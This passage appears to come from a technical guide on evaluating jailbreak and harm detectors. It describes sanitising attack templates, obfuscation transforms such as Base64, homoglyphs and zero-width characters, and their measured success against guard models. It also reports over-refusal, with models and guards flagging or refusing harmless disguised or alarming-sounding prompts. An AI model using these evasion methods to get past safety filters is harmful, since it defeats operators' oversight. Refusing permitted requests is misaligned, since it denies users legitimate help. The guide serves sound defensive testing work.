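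The choice of topic affects the result. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke, under policies averaging about 20 rules. The best model, GPT-5.5, got the full set right in 35.3% of cases when the rules had exceptions and conditions. When the researchers rewrote those policies around invented concepts, the figure fell to 12.9%. This task is much harder than judging whether a conversation breaks one rule, but the drop is a good reason to forbid an everyday subject, such as houseplants, rather than an imaginary substance that the policy has to define.

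A detector may also appear to follow a policy when it is responding to something else. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this by having the same image judged under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both are right. A tester can do the same with text. Under the houseplant ban, the detector should flag the fern question and pass the loaf question, and under a bread ban it should do the reverse. If it doesn't, it is not applying the policy reliably enough to use in the test.

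### Checking the sanitised items

AMTSO's *Suggested Methods for the Validation of Samples* (2016) recommends that antivirus testers check whether they have correctly labelled each sample as malicious, innocent or invalid. Sanitised templates need an "invalid" label too, for items that no longer make sense or still contain part of the original request. Two reviewers should label every item independently. If they disagree, a third person can decide, or the tester can leave the item out.

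The reviewers should first look for harmful details left in the template. A prompt written to ask about burglary may make its character a retired burglar, or mention locks several lines before the question. The baker's template has the same problem if bread is the forbidden subject. The word "baker" is a hint, so a detector may flag the template even when the apprentice asks about a fern. The tester would then record a false alarm without realising that the template still referred to bread. Changing "baker" to "shopkeeper" removes the hint, but the tester should record the edit because the wording is no longer the attacker's.

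A useful rule is to remove words that identify the harmful subject and keep those that could accompany any request, even if they sound alarming. For example, if a template tells the model to answer "however dangerous" the question is, those words press the model to comply whatever the user asks, so they are part of the technique. Removing them would make a harm detector less likely to flag the template and might make a technique detector less likely to recognise it. Even with this rule, reviewers will disagree about some phrases.

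AMTSO describes a similar difficulty with packed malware, since the packer itself can do suspicious things. It suggests identifying the packer's activity and removing it from the log before judging the sample. A tester can likewise run the template and the replacement separately to see whether the detector flags either one alone. Separating the parts is less conclusive for prompts, because a detector may flag only the combination.

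A detector can also react to the strangeness of a replacement. Nikolić and colleagues had to account for unusual subject matter when they reworded maths problems to mention bombs and other dangerous things, so that Claude's existing safety training would make it refuse them. To measure the effect of unusual subject matter separately, they made a second version with unicorns and magic potions. The largest Llama 3.1 model answered 95.1% of the standard problems correctly, but only 52.0% of the unicorn set. Errors in the rewriting may explain part of the difference. A tester can similarly put the replacement in an ordinary prompt, such as *My neighbour asks: how do I repot an overgrown house fern?* If the detector flags the replacement there under a policy that permits it, a flag inside the template is little evidence that the detector is reacting to the template.

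Reviewers should read each prompt from beginning to end after the replacement to check that its grammar and meaning still fit, because a template may refer back to the original request. For example, if the replacement is a question about bread but the template later asks for "the tools you would need to get inside", that sentence makes no sense and reveals what the original request was.

Authorised staff may later need the original wording to explain a surprising result, so the tester should keep it in a separate store with restricted access and link it to the sanitised item by a random number. A hash, a short code computed from the text, is a poor choice for this link because many harmful requests come from public datasets, and anyone could hash every entry and look for a match. The URL of the forum post where the collector found the template also belongs in the restricted store, since it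 leads to the harmful request. The sanitised item should carry only the name of the collection and the month.

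## Applying obfuscation transforms to the test items

People who write jailbreaks sometimes disguise the text, hoping that the detector will miss it but the model behind the detector can still read it. A tester can apply the same disguises, or transforms, to sanitised items and check whether the detector's verdicts change.

### Families of transforms

The table shows what some common transforms do to the word "bread".

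| Family | Transform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits | br34d |
| Character substitution | Homoglyphs, which are lookalike letters from another alphabet | breаd, with a Cyrillic *а* |
| Spacing and invisible characters | Punctuation between letters | b.r.e.a.d |
| Spacing and invisible characters | Zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen | bread, with an invisible character after each letter |
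| Standard encodings | Base64, which computers use to send files as plain text | YnJlYWQ= |
| Standard encodings | ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet | oernq |
| Transliteration | Spelling the sound in Cyrillic letters | бред |
| Translation | French | pain |
| Paraphrase | Other words for the same thing | baked dough |

Giarrusso and colleagues put misspellings, split words and rewording in a single family because they all make a request less like the text that safety training covered. For testing, the differences matter more. A program can recover the exact original from Base64 but not from a paraphrase. Some transforms also change the meaning by accident. For example, "bread" spelled in Cyrillic is the Russian word for nonsense, its French translation is "pain", which is also an English word, and the paraphrase "baked dough" could mean pizza.

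The tester also has to decide which part of the item to transform. This is usually the request when testing a harm detector and the template when testing a technique detector. If the whole template is in Base64, the prompt normally needs a plain-text sentence asking the model to decode it, and a detector may react to that sentence.

### Same meaning, same verdict

Software engineers have a method for programs whose correct output is hard to state in advance. They change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and look for cases where it doesn't. They call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines the rule being tested as an implication: if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs should be too. For a detector *d*, a text *x* and a transform *t*, the rule is:

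if *t(x)* means the same as *x*, then *d(t(x))* = *d(x)*

*MTTM* (2023) applied this method to software that filters toxic messages. Its eleven rules came from a study of how people on four platforms altered their messages. Under each rule, the altered message should get the same label as the original. Researchers have since written many more rules for language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) mentions 191 and reports about 560,000 tests using 36 of them.

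The method doesn't need a correct label for each item, so it takes little work to run on thousands of texts. But a detector that lets every text through never breaks the rule, so the results mean little without the detection rate and false positive rate on plain text.

The rule also fails for some definitions of a jailbreak. Microsoft's definition includes encoding tricks, so its detector may be right to flag a template in Base64 that it passes in plain form. Before the run, the tester should decide for each transform whether a changed verdict would be correct, just as they decide the correct verdicts for the plain templates.

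### Counting the verdicts that change

The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes after a transform. Suppose a technique detector flags 160 of 200 sanitised templates before the transform. Afterwards, it misses 60 of those 160 and flags 10 of the 40 it had missed. The flip rate is 70/200, or 35%, made up of 30% from flagged to passed and 5% from passed to flagged. Detection rates alone would show a fall from 80% to 55%, but not the 10 new flags. It helps to report the counts too, because the percentages don't show that 60 of a possible 160 items flipped one way and 10 of a possible 40 the other.

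A change in wording can flip verdicts mostly in one direction. *Style Over Substance* (2026) added wording to chatbot replies without changing their content, then tested models that judge such replies. Framing the replies as educational changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Adding a moralising ending changed 16 from safe to unsafe and none the other way. A single flip rate would show that the first change flipped more verdicts, but not that the two had opposite effects.

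A flipped verdict is not always a new error, since the first verdict may have been wrong. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compared verdicts with and without the kind of documents a search tool adds to a prompt. Its prompts were all harmful, so the researchers could count misses directly. The responses had no agreed labels, so they had to read 150 of the flips to judge whether the changes made users less safe.

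A language model judge can give two different verdicts on the same text, so some flips are unrelated to the transform. To measure these, the tester should send the unchanged items twice and treat the resulting flip rate as a baseline. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) similarly subtracted the flip rate for a placebo and found that paraphrasing raised the flip rate of detectors for AI agents by at most 1.4 percentage points.

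*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports much larger effects for paraphrase. It grouped texts by the detector's original confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, paraphrases reversed 50% of the confident "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.25% of the confident "safe" ones. Several detectors have round figures for the "unsafe" group, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the group contained few texts. The two papers tested different detectors on different material, so a tester can't assume that paraphrase will have either a small or a large effect on a particular product.

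### Checking that the text survived

A program can check Base64, ROT13 and other reversible encodings by decoding each item and comparing it with the original, character by character. If the two differ, the transform damaged the text and the tester should leave the item out. Lower-casing a text or replacing random letters with symbols loses information that no program can reliably restore, so a person should read a sample alongside the originals.

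Paraphrases need a check on meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. It runs the model in both directions and keeps the lower result:

score = min( *P*(*x′* follows from *x*), *P*(*x* follows from *x′*) )

Both directions are necessary because a paraphrase can lose part of the request. Someone who wants to bake a plain white loaf wants to bake a loaf, but the reverse does not follow. The method accepts a paraphrase only if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. This score becomes part of the test, so errors in it cause errors in the test, as *From Untestable to Testable* notes about its own similarity score. Long templates full of commands may be harder for these models than single sentences, so reviewers should read the items near the threshold.

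The next check is whether the protected model can read the transformed text. If it can't, a miss by the detector matters less, because an attacker gains little from the disguise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran this check on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All four could usually decode homoglyphs, but none could read Base64. Three read Unicode's mathematical bold letters without error, while the fourth, Mistral, could not read them at all and refused every request written in them, harmful or not. Larger models may well be able to read encodings that these could not. A tester can ask the protected model to restate a transformed question about bread and compare its answer with the original.

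It is harder to find out whether the detector itself can read the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Unread or Unenforced?* for two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, by training a probe on each guard's activations for plain prompts and then running it on encoded ones. The probe often seemed to recognise harmful content when it was only picking up the length of the prompt. Ordinary significance tests suggested the method worked for 17 of 19 transforms on one guard and 12 on the other. After they controlled for length and for the probe's results on text that the underlying model could not decode, only four transforms remained for each guard. In some cases with zero-width characters, the probe found harmful content in the activations although the guard had passed the prompt. More training on verdicts might fix that kind of miss, but not one where the guard never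 decoded the text, and a flip rate alone does not distinguish the two.

Transforms also change an item's length in tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example in which a 613-character passage takes up 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter-shift cipher. At that rate, a 300-token template would grow to about 690 tokens, which exceeds Prompt Guard 2's limit of 512. If the prompt is split to fit, the tester might blame the cipher for a miss that the split caused. Recording each item's token count before and after the transform makes such cases easy to find.

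### Putting ordinary text through the same transforms

A detector may flag disguised attacks only because they look unusual, so the tester also needs ordinary text in the same disguise. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how much difference this control can make by comparing how often each chat model refused 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, in plain text and in homoglyphs. The paper measured refusals by chat models, but a separate detector could react to the disguise in the same way.

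| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When the requests were written in homoglyphs, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones equally often, while Qwen still refused them at very different rates. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked Llama first. Llama's equal refusal rates were specific to the combination of model and transform. With mathematical bold letters, it refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

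These prompts also contained a sentence announcing that the text was encoded. To measure its effect separately, the researchers added the same sentence to unencoded requests. On two of the four models, the sentence caused more refusals of harmless requests than the strange characters did. A tester who adds decoding instructions should therefore include ordinary prompts that have the instructions but no encoding.

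Detectors don't necessarily have this tendency to reject everything. *Unread or Unenforced?* found little sign of it in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which had the opposite weakness and blocked no more than 2 in 100 prompts written in ciphers. The two guards differed by 22 percentage points in how often they blocked harmless prompts in plain text. Without that baseline, the difference could easily be attributed to the encoding.

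### Filtering by characters per token

Some detectors flag unusual text by design. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens for a language model, gives common words a token of their own and breaks unfamiliar strings into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan use this to detect encoded prompts. They divide a prompt's character count by its token count and flag the prompt if the result is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. Their 613-character passage has 4.8 characters per token in plain English and 2.1 in cipher.

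They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings, and report at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding and tokenizer. They chose each threshold using results on these same prompts, so the filter may be slightly less accurate on new ones. The prompts were mostly ordinary, including thousands of instructions about a computer game and questions about science, so the high accuracy means the filter flags encoded text almost regardless of its content.

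A filter designed to flag encoded text may suit an operator whose customers have no reason to send any. But it would look like an excellent jailbreak detector in a test containing only encoded jailbreak templates. If the tester adds harmless encoded questions, such as questions about bread, the filter should flag them at almost the same rate as the templates.

The ordinary text should also include unusual writing that isn't meant to hide anything. Programmers paste Base64 into chatbots when a file won't load. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside some words, and many emoji are made of several symbols joined by another zero-width character. A filter that removes or flags every invisible character would interfere with both.

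Zychlinski and Kainan found that the characters-per-token filter had much more difficulty telling encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. They propose a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. This tokenizer often splits a single Chinese character across several tokens, and decoding those tokens one at a time produces more characters than the original text contained. For ordinary English the two lengths are equal, so comparing them can identify text in other scripts. The comparison doesn't show whether that text is encoded, and the researchers do not address encoded Chinese and Arabic.

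Accented text needs its own group. Vietnamese and Polish use the Latin alphabet, but a tokenizer trained mostly on English may break their words into short pieces, and their accented letters may affect the second check. The filter can also scan a prompt a few tokens at a time to find a short encoded passage in otherwise plain text. This makes it more likely to flag a name, a web address or a product code, so the tester should include some of those too.

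### Detectors that decode first

A detector can decode encoded text and judge the result, instead of flagging the text for being encoded. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) added a decoding step to Llama Guard 3. This step tries Base64 first, then translates the prompt if it is in Zulu, and otherwise tries alphabet shifts one by one until a language identifier detects English. They also trained the guard on a sample of the ten kinds of jailbreak in their test.

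Llama Guard 3 on its own caught 2.55% of the harmful prompts in Base64, and DecipherGuard caught 98.74%. For the letter-shift cipher the rate rose from 4.84% to 84.91%, and for Zulu from 32.73% to 76.33%. Decoding accounted for only part of these gains. Across all ten kinds of jailbreak, the decoding step alone raised the detection rate from 57.65% to 76.23%, training alone raised it to 92.31%, and both together raised it to 94.05%. The paper's introduction gives a lower overall figure of 92.09%.

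To measure false alarms, Yang and colleagues used 2,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training language models. They don't mention encoding these prompts, so the false alarm rate applies to plain text. A harmless question about bread encoded in Base64 should pass, because the guard would receive the decoded English. But the decoding step could damage ordinary text. Under the published procedure, a French prompt that isn't valid Base64 is put through the alphabet shifts, and if the language identifier misclassifies one of the results as English, the guard will classify garbled text.

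### Transforms that the detector has trained on

A detector may do well on a transform because its developers trained it on that transform. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guard model for Russian and English. It lists eight transforms used in training and eight used in evaluation, with five in both. Leetspeak, zero-width characters and phonetic spelling appeared only in training. The table gives the results for the eight evaluation transforms, all on Russian requests.

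| Transform | Used in training | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 19.3% | 13.6% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Transliteration into Latin letters | Yes | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| All lower case | No | 3.3% | 4.6% |
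| All capitals | No | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 10.7% | 30.7% |

The 5.3% in the top row is for the 450 harmless requests that the researchers later transformed. They also report 1.6% for a larger set of plain requests, but that set is a less suitable baseline because it includes other texts.

The researchers claim that their guard scored highest of fifteen on the plain Russian requests, though three others did better on the transformed ones. They wrote the test set themselves and used it to make decisions during development, so they say the results may be optimistic. They also report that when they adjusted the training data, the guard repeatedly either caught more disguised harmful requests and flagged more disguised harmless ones, or did less of both.

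The guard missed far more harmful requests after informal rewriting, which was not in its training data, than after any other transform. But it handled lower-case text almost perfectly without training on it. Some transforms are harder than others, so comparing the "yes" and "no" rows doesn't show how much the training helped. An experiment with an earlier version of the guard provides better evidence. When the researchers removed wrong-keyboard text from its training data, the share of harmful requests it missed in that form rose from 35.7% to 62.6%.

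A held-out transform is one that was kept out of the detector's training. Testers rarely know what another company's detector was trained on, so they can seldom be sure that a transform is new to it. Base64 and leetspeak are poor choices for held-out transforms because they are so common. A new set of letter substitutions is better, although a detector trained on similar ones may still have an advantage. The report should label each transform as used in training, held out or unknown, and give the results for each one separately.

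The texts need to be new as well. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to find cases in which a guard had apparently represented the harmful content but passed it anyway. On encoded versions of prompts the probe had already encountered in plain form, it found 17 such cases per 100 for one guard and 23 for the other. With new prompts, the figures fell to 8 and 7, because the probe had partly been recognising the earlier prompts. A detector trained on a plain template may likewise recognise it under a transform that was never in the training data. Oblakov and colleagues searched for overlaps between their training and test data by comparing runs of words, but they warn that this method can't find transformed texts.

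Their guard also shows how a developer's definitions can conflict. Its built-in instructions list hiding a request in leetspeak or Base64 as a kind of attack, but in its training data a disguised text keeps the label of the original, so a harmless one counts as safe. A tester would have to ask the developers which definition applies before deciding whether the guard should flag a question about bread written in Base64.

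### Open tools and what to record

Several free tools can apply the transforms. Promptfoo has options for Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, separate from its library of jailbreak templates. garak includes tests based on encoded text, and PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, has "converters" for encodings, character changes and translation. Some of the tools' built-in test cases are harmful, so the tester should apply the transforms to sanitised items instead.

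Detector developers use these tools too. Oblakov and colleagues put harmful requests into templates from PyRIT, garak and two other sources to make 19,398 of their training examples. Testing their guard with the same templates would partly measure memorisation of its training data.

The name of a transform is not enough to reproduce it. Oblakov and colleagues used one version of their wrong-keyboard transform for training and another for evaluation, and the two treated six Russian letters differently. An early build of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests under the evaluation version. After they made the two versions match and rebalanced the training data, a later build missed 12.5%. Other things changed between the builds, so the mismatch may not account for the whole difference. Still, a tester who had recorded only "wrong keyboard layout" would have had no reason to suspect a mismatch.

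*LLMORPH* (2026), a metamorphic testing tool for language models, is a good model for the records. It saves the original input, the changed input, both outputs and whether the pair broke the rule. A detector test should add the following for each item:

- the tool and its exact version, the transform and its settings, and the order if there was more than one
- the random seed, the number that lets a program repeat the same random choices
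- the detector's version, its threshold and both scores, if it gives them
- an identifier for the original template, because transformed copies of one template are not independent samples

The tester should save the transformed text, whether or not the code is later made public. A seed is enough to reproduce random capitals with the same version of the code, but it is not enough to reproduce a paraphrase from a hosted language model, because the provider may update the model. Invisible characters are safer stored as numeric codes, since they can disappear when someone opens the file in a spreadsheet or copies the text from a web page. Some applications also remove these characters before the prompt reaches the detector. If possible, the tester should also log the text the detector receives. Otherwise, the tester may conclude that the detector can handle invisible characters when it never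 received them.

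## Testing whether a detector reacts to the template or to the request

A detector that flags a complete attack may be reacting to the template, the harmful request or only the combination. To find out which, a tester can compare its results on four groups of prompts: harmful requests with and without templates, and harmless requests with and without the same templates.

### Comparing the four groups

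The table gives invented flag rates for one detector.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request | Effect of harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a template | 92% | 85% | 7 points |
| On its own | 60% | 2% | 58 points |
| Effect of the template | 32 points | 83 points | |

Putting a harmless request inside a template raises the flag rate from 2% to 85%. Inside a template, replacing the harmless request with a harmful one adds only 7 percentage points. So the detector reacts mostly to the template when there is one, although it also flags many harmful requests that have no template.

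A tester who ran only complete attacks and ordinary questions would see the 92% and the 2%, which look excellent, but could not tell whether the template or the request caused the flags. Some published tests have this gap. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests a small detector on 100 harmful requests across six families of attack, and on 80 harmless prompts. Of the harmless prompts, 30 are recipes, trivia and science questions and 50 touch on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine, but apparently none is inside an attack template. A detector could do well on much of this test just by recognising templates.

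When flag rates are close to 100%, the difference between them can understate the effect of harmfulness. This detector already flags 85% of harmless requests inside templates, so harmfulness could add at most 15 points, even if the detector scores harmful ones much higher. If the detector outputs scores, the tester should compare those too, or repeat the calculation at a stricter threshold.

An average flag rate can also hide differences between templates. A rate of 85% could mean that 17 of 20 templates set off the detector whatever the request, or that all 20 do so with most requests. In the first case, the detector may have learned those 17 templates and have little ability to recognise new ones. The tester should put every request into every template, unless that produces too many prompts to run, and check the flag rate for each template.

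A template also makes a prompt longer and often adds a story, and either change could raise the flag rate. To check this, the tester can add a fifth group, with harmless requests inside an innocent wrapper of similar length, such as an extended version of the baker's scene. If the detector flags 30% of those, part of the 83-point effect probably isn't due to jailbreak wording.

### Reading the rates for each kind of detector

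Suppose the detector is a technique detector, which should flag both template groups and pass both groups without templates. It detects templates fairly well, missing 8% of those with harmful requests and 15% of those with harmless ones. But it also flags 60% of bare harmful requests, which contain no jailbreak wording. An operator might welcome those flags, but they would inflate a count of jailbreak attempts. Because the miss rate is 7 points higher with harmless requests, a sanitised test would slightly underestimate how often this detector catches the same templates with harmful requests.

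The same figures are much worse for a harm detector. It flags 85% of harmless requests inside templates, all of them false alarms. It misses 40% of bare harmful requests, and its 92% detection rate inside templates is probably due in large part to the templates. If attackers switched to wording the detector didn't recognise, the detection rate could fall towards 60%, or lower if the new wording also disguised the request.

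Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, published a grid of this kind, with a middle level for borderline requests. They compared detectors on direct requests and on requests rewritten as jailbreaks. LLM Guard, an open-source detector, flagged 79.9% of the harmful jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the harmful requests asked directly. For Meta's Prompt Guard the figures were 54.5% and 4.9%. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two columns the wrong way round, because its separate breakdown of direct requests by subject also has both detectors flagging almost none.)

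Mariaccia and colleagues count the missed direct requests as failures because they expect every detector to tell harmful content from harmless content, even when someone uses a jailbreak technique to ask a harmless question. That standard is reasonable for an operator with only one detector, but Prompt Guard is meant to detect jailbreak wording, so it should pass a harmful question that contains none. Its score of 54.5% on jailbreaks is a more serious weakness. They report that both detectors recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings such as Base64.

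*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger benchmark from some of the same researchers, has the same ambiguity. It applies 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, giving 6,406 prompts. On jailbreak detection, general-purpose language models acting as judges had a lower median false positive rate than specialised detectors. Some of that advantage may come from the labels, if the benchmark counts a false positive when a detector correctly flags a jailbreak technique applied to a harmless request.

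### Which groups need the live set

The two groups with harmless requests contain only sanitised text, so anyone on the testing team can build and run them. The two groups with harmful requests need the live set. Bare harmful requests are less dangerous to store than complete attacks, and many are already public, but they should be the same requests that appear inside the templates. Otherwise the 32-point difference could come from the choice of requests.

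Without a live set, a tester can still measure the 85% and the 2%, but not whether harmful requests affect detection. The detector in the example could have flagged 86% or 99% of the complete attacks with the same sanitised results.

If the operator can change a harm detector's policy to ban a harmless stand-in topic, the tester can fill all four groups with harmless text. Under the ban on houseplant advice, the tester sends the forbidden fern question and the permitted loaf question, each with and without a template. The results can show whether a template makes the detector flag permitted requests or miss forbidden ones.

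### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

The 2% figure for bare harmless requests depends on which harmless requests the tester chooses. Questions about bread in ordinary wording may give a very different figure from questions worded like harmful requests.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on probes. They trained each probe to separate one dataset of harmful requests from one of ordinary requests, using the last-token activations of each prompt from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

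This result is less impressive than it looked because a much simpler classifier, which only counted words and short runs of words, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same task, and above 95% in most cases. The two kinds of request evidently differed so much in wording that a classifier could separate them without using their meaning.

The team then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested 24 combinations of four harmful datasets, three models and two sets of ordinary requests used to train the probes. A correct probe would have flagged none of the rewritten requests, but these probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the combination.

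To check whether the phrasing was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the original pattern. The probes then classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrased requests as harmless. The table shows the share of correct classifications at each stage.

| Model | Source of the requests | Harmful originals | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
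|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The type of classifier made little difference. When the team replaced their usual method with logistic regression or a small neural network, accuracy on the rewritten requests was still about 23% to 30%. The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a public set of questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. And they did badly on harmful requests from datasets they hadn't been trained on.

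Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned superficial patterns and not harmfulness. The paraphrase result is good evidence for this, because paraphrasing changed only the wording of harmless requests. But some of GPT-4o's rewrites may have been odd as well as harmless. For example, the instructions suggested changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing could remove such oddness along with the original phrasing, so the phrasing may not account for the whole recovery.

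The researchers also asked the underlying language models directly whether requests were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But these figures are for the original datasets, on which the probes were also very accurate. To compare the two fairly, the models would have to judge the rewritten requests too.

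The results also may not apply to a company's detector, which may have a better design and much more varied training data. The researchers trained simple probes, each on a single pair of datasets. The harmful datasets consisted mostly of direct requests without jailbreak templates, so the experiment measures how the phrasing of a request affects a probe, not how a template does.

The bare harmless group should include some requests that match the harmful ones in grammar and length, and some paraphrases of those matched requests. If a detector flags 2% of ordinary questions, 40% of matched requests and 3% of the paraphrases, it is reacting to the phrasing of the request, which may also explain part of its apparent recognition of harm in the live set.

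### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Another way to test for superficial reactions is to put words common in attacks into harmless sentences. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) does this in a dataset called NotInject. One example is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. The dataset concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input to take over its task, but much of the wording also appears in jailbreaks.

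They began by ranking words by frequency in ordinary prompts and in attacks, and calculated for each word *w*:

difference = rank of *w* in ordinary prompts − rank of *w* in attacks

A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary prompts and 50th in attacks is a candidate because its ranks differ by 1,950. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one trigger word, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked them. In the 2024 tests, four open-source detectors, including an early Prompt Guard, each flagged at least 40% of the 339 sentences.

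*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for eight guard models. The table gives the number of sentences each guard flagged out of the 113 in each set.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
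| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Granite | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Only Granite, an IBM model, reached a substantial rate, which rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Differences of one or two sentences between the other guards could easily be due to chance. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model.

The four detectors that did badly in 2024 were looking for injection wording, so "ignore" was a useful clue. The guards in the 2026 table are mainly harm detectors, for which that word is less relevant, so their better results should not be read as two years of progress on the same problem. Llama Guard 3 was already good at passing these sentences in the 2024 tests, although Li and Liu found that it missed too many attacks.

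Harm detectors are more likely to wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain words associated with harm. Lek and colleagues also ran their guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 5 of the 339 NotInject sentences. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the PHTest prompts, the two sizes of Granite flagged 27% and 72%, and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%.

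A low rate on either set can also come from a detector that flags very little. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of PHTest, but at the default threshold it was also among the worst guards in the comparison on datasets that mixed safe and unsafe text, so it probably missed a lot of harmful material.

### Pseudo-malicious prompts

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-malicious" for harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then ran it on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, a public benchmark.

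| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

False positives rose sharply for SelfDefend and HSF and roughly doubled for GradCuff and GradSafe. They fell or barely changed for the other four detectors, although the paper describes a sharp increase for most detectors. MTK is the team's own detector, and a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were pseudo-malicious.

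Training a detector on such prompts reduces false positives, but sometimes it also makes the detector miss more jailbreaks. When Zhang and colleagues added them to SelfDefend's training data as harmless examples, its false positive rate on these prompts fell from 55% to 26% and it still caught 99% of the jailbreaks. SaP's false positive rate fell from 3% to 1%, but its detection rate dropped from 73% to 41%.

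The threshold also has a large effect. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe flagged only 2 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (0.2%), compared with the 9% that Zhang and colleagues found. But *HE-Guardrail* used a much more permissive threshold, at which GradSafe flagged only 1 of 805 ordinary prompts. The paper attributes the low rate to this threshold, not to a better detector.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

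Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged most harmless rewrites, while several of Lek and colleagues' guards flagged almost none of the NotInject sentences. Both results can hold because Wang and colleagues kept the whole sentence pattern of a harmful request and replaced its content, while NotInject consists of new sentences that contain single words from attacks. A detector can learn that "ignore" is usually harmless and still react to a sentence that follows the pattern of an attack.

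The detectors also differed in their training data. The probes were trained on one harmful dataset and one ordinary one, so they could easily tell the two apart by phrasing. Guard models usually train on larger mixtures, some of which contain harmless text that resembles harmful text. For example, LLaDA-Guard's training data came from two public safety datasets, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

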